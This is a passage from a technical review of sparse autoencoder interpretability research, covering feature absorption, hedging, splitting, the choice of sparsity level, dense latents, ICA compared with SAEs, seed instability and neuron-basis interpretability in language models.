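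### The word "short"

The best-known case comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $t$. If we ignore everything else, the activation for "sun" is $s$ and the activation for "short" is $s+t$. Two different SAEs, each with two latents, can reconstruct these activations perfectly.

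| | Separate code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the two latents | $s$ and $t$ | $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ |
| Active on "sun" | $s$ | $s$ |
| Active on "short" | $s$ and $t$ | $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbed code has a lower loss for any positive sparsity penalty. It needs the S latent to stay off for "short", so the encoder can read the activation along $s-t$ instead of $s$, which gives a score of 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". An analyst would find a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but has an unexplained exception, and a "short" latent that also carries the S direction. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

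Training can reach the absorbed code gradually. Let the encoder read along $s-\delta t$ and let the second latent write along $t+\delta s$, rescaled to length one. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the L1 penalty on "short", divided by $\lambda$, is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. The proof by Chanin and colleagues uses the same family of codes without the rescaling. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, it compares only codes within that family, so it doesn't show that the best possible SAE absorbs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves something more general. With an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, no locally optimal dictionary has a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction.

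Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature and left the two unrelated features intact. Absorption was partial when the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, also showed absorption, because representing both features with one active latent leaves another free to reduce the error elsewhere.

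To look for absorption in language models, the team prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word, after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For comparison, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activations) for each letter. None of the public Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. One SAE had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A different latent activated on "short" and its variants. Its direction had about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the S probe, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

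Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the team removed the S component from the "short" latent's direction, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction on "short", even though the latent that appeared to represent S was inactive.

The team then measured how often absorption happens. Their absorption rate counts a word when the probe classifies it correctly, none of the main latents for the letter activate, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and absorption also occurred in SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.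 Absorption limits the use of latents as detectors, because a latent for deception could miss specific kinds of deception and still look reliable in a list of its strongest examples.

Dorrell's result also means that a lack of general and specific latents that fire together is poor evidence that a network has no hierarchy, since the objective removes such pairs. On the kind of text used in training, no pair among 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small violated his conditions. Violations did appear on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia, and most were hierarchical.

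A high price on active latents can instead make the specific features disappear. *HiPACE* (2026), which also calls this absorption, considers $k$ active children of one parent, each with a distinctive part of length $\alpha$. Keeping the children separate costs $k\lambda$ if each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using only a latent for their shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

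$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the threshold is 2 for two children and 1.11 for ten. Absorbing the S feature into "short" has no such threshold, because it doesn't increase the error.

### Why larger dictionaries keep dividing

Absorption leaves a general latent with exceptions, while in feature splitting a larger dictionary replaces the general latent with several specific ones. Dorrell gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, which a larger SAE splits into latents for parts of base64 such as its digits and its letters. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They consider this kind of splitting less harmful than absorption because both latents are easy to find and label.

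The L1 penalty encourages splitting because an activation that combines two latents with different directions has a lower penalty if it gets its own latent. For example, if two perpendicular latents reconstruct an activation with strengths 3 and 4, the penalty is $7\lambda$. A new latent that points directly at the activation needs a strength of only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, which reduces the penalty to $5\lambda$.

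Combining unrelated features also reduces the number of active latents. Given three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", can do so with only one active. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this composition. The combined latents give a sparser code even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

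Dorrell's analysis gives a dictionary size beyond which extra latents don't lower the loss, but that size depends on the data and the penalty. Each activation lies on a ray that starts at the decoder's offset, and with a very small penalty, the loss stops falling once every ray has its own latent. For points arranged in a cross, an SAE with 30 latents used only four. Ten independent on-off features, however, can form 1,023 combinations, each on its own ray. An SAE with ten latents can recover the ten features, but a larger one can lower its loss by giving combinations their own latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a distribution on which even a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

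A stronger sparsity penalty lowers the dictionary size at which adding latents stops helping. With the basic SAE loss, a new latent is worth adding only if some activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small networks with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times as large as the hidden layer. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With 0.01, it kept growing, and with 10, the SAE suppressed the features entirely.

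The paper interprets the plateau as evidence that the SAE is measuring the network's own structure. But Dorrell's condition predicts a plateau for any data if the penalty is strong enough, so a plateau doesn't by itself show that the count is right. Some growth is also real. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which doubling the dictionary size produced new concepts in about a third of the larger SAE's latents, while the rest described familiar concepts more sparsely.

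### When there are too few latents

A small dictionary avoids some splitting but creates a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, which can be thought of as "dog" (direction $p$) and "labrador" (direction $c$). In one test, "dog" occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with "labrador" on 5%, and "labrador" never occurred alone. Ideally, the latent would represent "dog" and ignore "labrador".

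Let the latent point along $\cos\varphi\,p+\sin\varphi\,c$, and use the same direction to read and write. The average squared error is then

$$0.20\sin^2\varphi+0.05\,(1-\sin2\varphi).$$

A pure "dog" latent has $\varphi=0$ and an error of 0.050. Tilting it slightly toward "labrador" increases the error on other dogs in proportion to $\varphi^2$ but reduces the error on labradors in proportion to $\varphi$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. The best angle satisfies $\tan2\varphi=\tfrac12$, which reduces the error to 0.038 and gives "labrador" a weight 0.24 times that of "dog". In the trained SAE, this ratio was about a quarter.

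When an SAE has too few latents, a latent can include part of the direction of a feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. Fitting an SAE with a single latent and no penalty is the same as finding the leading principal component of the data without subtracting the mean, so an SAE with too few latents has some of the same problems as PCA. Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion for the L1 objective. A dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent can be optimal only if the "dog" latent includes some of the "labrador" direction.

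Hedging also occurs between features that have no hierarchy. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's offset included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging between some positively correlated features, because mixing them makes the latent fire more often, but it did not prevent hedging between hierarchical or negatively correlated features.

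| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What it improves | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Latents for the two features | Both have one | Only one has one |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Part of the SAE affected | Encoder and decoder differently | Encoder and decoder alike |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | Wider | Narrower |

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the team added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. An old latent that had included part of a missing feature should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. The team measured how far the old latents' directions moved within the space of the new latents, and compared this with their movement within the space of 64 random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded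 to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most had responded to an HTML attribute often used to link to them.

This measure can't show that every change corrects a mixed latent, because an SAE that divides a curved concept among neighbouring latents would also have to move them when it gained another latent. But the dependence on width matches the toy models, and those models predict hedging in relationships like the one in the style sheet example.

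### Matryoshka and other remedies

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring each of their nested dictionaries to reconstruct the activation, which increases the loss when a latent fails to fire on a token that has its feature. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. On "short", that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the S latent fires, because the direction $t$ is missing, and 2 if it stays off.

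Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 40 were active on average.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train, but it did better in tests of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected. Its slightly worse reconstruction is not surprising, since absorption and splitting help an SAE reconstruct well with few active latents.

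But a small inner dictionary is itself a narrow SAE. It has the S latent but no latent for "short", so hedging can occur. Penalizing absorption therefore tends to mix some of the "short" direction into the S latent. A first-letter test can show that the exceptions are gone without revealing this mixing.

The hedging paper tests a way to balance the two errors. Absorption puts a negative amount of the specific feature into the general latent's encoder, while hedging puts in a positive amount. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, the two effects nearly cancelled when the inner dictionary's loss had a weight of 0.25. On Gemma-2-2B, the best overall results came from making each dictionary's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one, so the smallest of five had a weight of about 0.32. This beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing, splitting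 and one test of concept removal, though larger weights did better on another removal test. One set of weights can't balance every family of features, because the right weight depends on how often the features in a family occur together.

Other remedies change what the SAE compares or how it encodes. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to objectives that assess sparsity separately for each input. It adds a term that encourages consistency across inputs, and it reports less of both problems without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy directly. Better encoders do not fully solve the problem. Matching-pursuit SAEs had recovered a small artificial hierarchy, but *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that on larger synthetic data they could use the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

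### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it is limited to too few active latents per input. For example, suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 10% of inputs, occur together on another 10%, and are absent from the rest. The true average L0 is 0.4. Limiting an SAE with two latents to one active latent per input lowers its average L0 to 0.3.

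With the correct directions, the SAE must drop a feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.10. If each latent instead tilts by an angle $\varphi$ toward the other feature, the error is

$$0.20\sin^2\varphi+0.10\,(1-\sin2\varphi).$$

The minimum is 0.059, at a tilt of 22.5 degrees. The wrong dictionary reduces the error by 41% with the same number of active latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88. Choosing between SAEs by their reconstruction at the same L0 is common practice, but here it would reject the correct dictionary. They also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary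 isn't a local minimum, so initializing an SAE with the correct features doesn't help. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct features drifted away from them when its L0 was 1.8.

An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents but left many correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Training that lowered L0 from 20 to 11 still found the features, but training that started at 2 and raised it did not fully recover. Starting too high therefore seems safer when the true L0 is unknown.

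In a real network nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. When many latents include parts of the same features, their directions overlap. The measure is the average overlap between all pairs of the $m$ latents,

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|d_i^\top d_j|,$$

where the $d_i$ have length one. An analyst trains SAEs with different L0 values and looks for the one where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest. In the toy model, this was the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can identify a known concept, also peaked near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

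The measure is better at ruling out a value that is far too low than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. The toy features were also perpendicular, but related features in a network may point in similar directions, so the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

There may be no single correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma appeared cleaner than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. In the first-letter experiments, the latents for letters were most accurate at even lower values, about 25 to 50 in Gemma's first 13 layers and about 50 to 100 in later layers. In sparser SAEs, these latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and denser SAEs had the opposite problem. An L0 that suits the average probing task can therefore be wrong for a particular feature.

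### Features that are nearly always on

Some information, such as how far the current word is from the start of the sentence, is useful on almost every token. An SAE can't leave out a strong feature of this kind without adding reconstruction error on most tokens, so it represents the feature despite the sparsity penalty, though often in an unexpected form.

Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 80% of tokens and 0 on the rest. A latent for the feature has an average L1 penalty of $0.8\lambda$. If the decoder's offset includes the feature at full strength, a latent pointing in the opposite direction can remove it from the other 20% of tokens, with an average penalty of only $0.2\lambda$. Both codes reconstruct the feature perfectly. In the code with the lower penalty, an analyst would see a latent for the feature's absence and none for its presence.

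Dorrell shows that the best offset for a continuously varying quantity under a small penalty is its median. With nonnegative coefficients, the quantity is split between two opposite latents, one active above the median and one below it, each on at most half the tokens. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is also the minimum, so one latent is enough.

SAEs trained on language models do contain such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Most of those firing on more than 30% had a nearly exact opposite. To test whether dense latents come from the training procedure, the team removed from the activations the directions these latents span, then trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number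 of sparse latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations. Longer training did not reduce their number.

Some of them also correspond to known functions. One group tracks the token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text, and another raises or lowers the probability of words that start with a particular letter. A third group lies mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. Removing one of these directions changed how certain the model was, but the change was much smaller when the team froze the step that rescales activations before the output. This suggests that the direction controls the model's confidence through that step.

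Other dense latents have no fixed meaning. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team pushed activations toward one latent or the other and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from elsewhere. The latents may track the current topic, in which case no single label would be correct.

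The evidence that the dense directions are real is stronger than the evidence that each dense latent is a separate feature. Removing a whole subspace can't show which axes within it the network uses, and the division into opposite pairs depends on the SAE. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappeared when Sun and colleagues used an activation function that allows negative values.

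## Do different objectives and repeated runs find the same features?

Absorption, hedging and opposite pairs all follow from what a sparsity objective rewards. Researchers can test how much of a dictionary comes from the objective by running a different objective on similar activations. They can also keep the objective and change only the random seed.

### ICA on language models

In 2023, ICA looked like a poor alternative to sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared several sets of directions in Pythia-70M. GPT-4 described each direction from its strongest examples, GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's values on other text, and the direction's score was the correlation between predicted and real values. In an MLP layer, directions from sparse coding scored higher than single neurons, while those from PCA and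 ICA did not. The comparison wasn't quite even, because a sparse latent has a threshold that sets weak values to zero and an ICA component has none. Without their thresholds, the sparse directions still had the best overall scores, but their descriptions became almost useless for predicting their values on randomly chosen text.

Liu and Han blame the 2023 work's implementation, a standard version of FastICA that often fails to converge on language model activations. A few activations are far longer than the rest, and a few components keep oscillating after the others have stabilised, so the usual stopping rule rejects the whole layer. Liu and Han scaled every activation to length one before whitening and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stabilised. These changes raised the number of accepted layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 out of 12, using a million activations per layer.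 For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components until the fit succeeded.

Their explanation is plausible, but they used other models and other tests, so their results don't show how much of the 2023 failure it explains. The rescaling is also part of the choice of objective, as whitening is, because it discards the length of each activation and limits how much one extreme token can influence a component.

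Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and sampled 50 stabilised components from each for annotation. The first annotators gave 127 of the 150 a high-confidence label. A second expert then wrote new prompts that should or should not activate each of the 127. The prompts supported 121 labels fully and six partly. The second expert had seen the original labels, which makes agreement more likely. Still, if ICA had fitted a direction to noise in the original million tokens, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to new prompts as its label predicts.

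The prompts are better evidence than the kurtosis scores, because Liu and Han compared the scores with those of random directions instead of the best directions that ICA finds in matched noise. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a direction aimed at a single noise point has an excess kurtosis of about 5. Four of the 43 confidently labelled Gemma components scored less than that, so kurtosis alone could not have ruled out noise for them.

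### Why unusual components need little context

Liu and Han measured how much text a component needs by using its strongest examples, usually about 20. They gave the model only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11, stopping when the component was again among the 15 strongest components and had the same sign as before. The average number of tokens needed is the component's effective receptive field. Five labelled components from GPT-2 Small show how widely it varies.

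| Component's label | Tokens needed | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
| Scientific citation | 2.0 | 33 |
| Gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| Reference to a spokesperson | 5.3 | 24 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 7.7 | 23 |

Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens (the rank correlation over all components was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models). There were clear exceptions. A Qwen component that seemed to respond to a memorised string of code had an excess kurtosis of 184 but needed at least 11 tokens.

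The formula for on-off features may explain this tendency. An on-off component has an excess kurtosis of 298 if it is on for about one token in 300, and about 30 if it is on for one in 35. A detector for a single word is on only when the word appears, but a component for gaming language can stay on for a whole passage, so ranking by kurtosis puts the word detector above the topic component.

The way recovery is measured may also account for part of the correlation. In one of Liu and Han's examples, a score of about 2 was enough for 14th place. With that cutoff, a component that peaks at 22 could lose nine-tenths of its strength in a shortened text and still count as recovered, while one that peaks at 5 could lose only three-fifths.

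Of the 143 sampled components that the annotators assigned to a type, 98 responded to local patterns, such as words, short phrases or surface forms like an initial letter, which are easy to spot in a list of top examples. In Liu and Han's full list of labels, the components with the lowest kurtosis were rarely readable. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and only one of them got a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140.

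Only one sampled component had negative excess kurtosis. Its value of −1.1 matches that of an on-off feature that is on 29% of the time. The annotators could not label it, and it needed at least 11 tokens of context. It may be an artefact, or a common, context-dependent feature of the kind that a list of top examples explains poorly. A researcher who judged ICA by how many of its components people could label would count it as a failure in either case.

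### What ICA and SAEs have in common

Liu and Han also compared ICA with public SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. One test, sparse probing, takes a topic such as world news, picks the few components that best separate texts about it from other texts, and trains a classifier on those components alone. ICA did about as well as the SAEs and better than PCA in all three models. At full size, ICA only rotates and rescales the coordinates that PCA finds, so its advantage over PCA comes from the choice of axes. For these topics, non-Gaussian axes concentrate more of the useful information in a few components than high-variance axes do.

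A second test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the components most associated with one topic and checks whether this degrades the classifier for that topic more than those for other topics. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but the SAEs caught up, and in some cases overtook it, as the number grew. This is partly because a given number of components is a much larger share of an ICA basis than of an SAE with many thousands of latents. Liu and Han warn that the test is sensitive to its settings.

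ICA and SAEs often found different directions, even though their scores were similar. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with it. Among the components they had sampled for annotation, the median similarity was 0.44 in GPT-2 Small, 0.43 in Gemma and 0.42 in Qwen. A cosine of 0.44 means the SAE direction accounts for only about 19% of the squared length of the ICA direction.

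The lowest cosine in the GPT-2 sample, 0.10, belonged to a component for the word "water". A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,000 latents, so this component had no real counterpart in the SAE, even though its label passed the second audit. But cosine can understate agreement. Both methods found the word "after" but gave it different directions. The component's cosine with its nearest latent was only 0.44, although that latent was the most active one in the SAE on the component's top example.

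The methods' components also activate differently across a sentence. In a sentence about depositing a check at a bank, the strongest SAE latents mostly peaked at a single token or a short span, while several ICA components rose over "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". An analyst could conclude from the SAE that the model stores separate events and from ICA that it tracks a financial context. Some of this difference comes from the SAE's threshold, which removes the weak values that make an ICA trace look smooth.

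When ICA and an SAE find the same feature, that is better evidence for the feature than either result alone, because absorption and hedging come from the SAE loss, which ICA doesn't use. The evidence would be stronger if the two objectives had less in common. Both tend to favour heavy tails, so both methods could miss a feature that is on half the time.

### Changing only the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they matched latents between SAEs using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the directions the latents read and once on the directions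 they write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. This rule is fairly generous, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees.

A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), used many more runs. It counted a latent as reappearing if the decoder direction of any latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

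| SAEs compared | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two on Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents each | Paulo and Belrose | 42% of latents shared |
| Two on Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents each | Paulo and Belrose | 30% of latents shared |
| Nine on Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents each | Paulo and Belrose | About 35% of latents found in only one SAE |
| 96 on GPT-2, 16,384 latents each | Gerasimov and colleagues | A latent reappears in about 75% of other runs on average |

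In the nine-run result, 35% of latents still had no partner after eight comparisons. If every latent had the same 42% chance of being shared with each new SAE, only about 1% would still be without one, so some latents must be much less reproducible than others. Gerasimov and colleagues directly observed that many of their latents came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

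Agreement also depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported more than 90% agreement, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

A latent without a partner can still have a clear meaning. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its best match in the other SAE had an alignment of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss patterns that people would easily interpret.

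Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. An SAE's least reproducible latents are thus often narrow surface patterns, which are also common among the components that kurtosis ranks highly.

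### Different latents in the same space

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the SAE loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. Gerasimov and colleagues add that two runs may also disagree because they find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes.

The circle from the manifold experiments shows how this can happen. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on it, and turning all three by the same angle gives an equally good set. If one run's set is turned by 60 degrees relative to another's, every latent has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. None would count as shared, although both runs had captured the circle perfectly. With seven latents, the nearest counterpart is never more than 26 degrees away, so the cosine is always at least 0.9 and all seven would count as shared, even though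 the data don't favour one rotation over another. A run can therefore capture real structure without matching another run, and a match doesn't prove that either run found the right axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2 by training a simple classifier to tell unstable latents from the rest by their directions alone. A classifier trained on one SAE worked almost as well on another, so the unstable latents point into similar parts of the space in each run. Their directions also spanned fewer effective dimensions, about 59% to 65% of those available, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Two random subspaces this large would still overlap heavily, so the classifier's transfer is stronger evidence than the overlap.

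Leask and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that latents also change with dictionary size and are not basic parts. As Paulo and Belrose describe it, a "meta-SAE" can break a latent into more specific ones. It treats the directions of one SAE as data and looks for a sparse code for them. In the earlier example of nine coloured-shape latents, a meta-SAE could describe the "red triangle" direction as the sum of "red" and "triangle".

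This is good evidence that the first SAE's latents aren't indivisible, but weaker evidence that the parts are the network's real features, because the meta-SAE also assumes sparsity and would have its own problems with splitting and absorption. Paulo and Belrose conclude that there are many useful ways to divide activation space into categories, and that researchers can divide each category further.

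### Making SAEs agree

Researchers have proposed several methods to make SAEs more stable. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, anchor each direction to reference points derived from the data, which limits how much the directions can differ between runs. Other approaches give the latents an order, assign groups of them a target frequency, or train on text the model generated, which may suit the model better than outside text.

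Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear in other runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary made from the least reproducible latents did much worse. But in a related test, further training moved some stable latents toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

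*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a constraint on the SAE's weights. It counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, which excludes latents that training has shrunk to nothing. This filter is sensible, but it complicates comparisons between methods, because the share of living latents that agree can rise either when latents agree more or when those that disagreed no longer count as alive.

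To claim that an SAE has listed the network's features, a researcher needs different runs to agree, but agreement isn't enough, because runs with the same objective can all make the same mistake. The SAE loss favours absorbing "starts with S" into "short" whatever the seed, so the same faulty pair of latents could appear every time. PCA returns the same components every time it runs on the same data, provided their variances are distinct, yet it did worse than ICA and SAEs at sparse probing.

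SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection. Another group had used these SAEs to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma, and Paulo and Belrose think that group's positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

### Axes fixed by the architecture

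The neurons of a trained network don't depend on an analyst's random seed, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes and nobody has to search for them. Researchers had largely abandoned them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

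Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have grown outward from one pattern. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last patterns unrelated. The neuron's history makes the connection clear, but it also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says the figure also changes with how far down the list of weak activations one looks.

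*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John" to the model's output (the tool is called John the Ripper). Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of those inputs did not mention John.

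Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also answered two other objections. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, so each layer does not have its own code. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

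The 1% and the 90% measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many poles have one function across all the text that activates them, while Shone and Dunlap ask whether a neuron writes several things at once. Both results make neurons look more useful, but neither replicates the other.

Linda Linsefors's *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) offers a way to accept much of this without giving up superposition. Linsefors expects networks to store overlapping features in the residual stream, the main pathway between layers, but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, MLP neurons can be readable while the residual stream still needs a search method. ICA Lens and many SAEs work on the residual stream, where neurons don't provide a list of everything the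 stream contains.

### How many neurons are enough?

The main measurements behind Goodfire's case come from a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest. Language model agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where a neuron fired from random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

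This fits with what Arora and colleagues found about neuron sparsity, but the exact figure depends on the counting rule, even for the same model and the same axes. A post by inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and had left alone a shared expert that processes every token. If the shared expert is counted too, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer gives 12% for the same rise in loss.

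The post also reports that larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of the model's total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose in all four families of ordinary models tested, by a factor of between 1.4 and 20.

Some of the neatness of expert neurons may come from the router, the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts. If the router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, its neurons will seem selective on those tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. At the time of the post, inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends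 much less on the token's identity.

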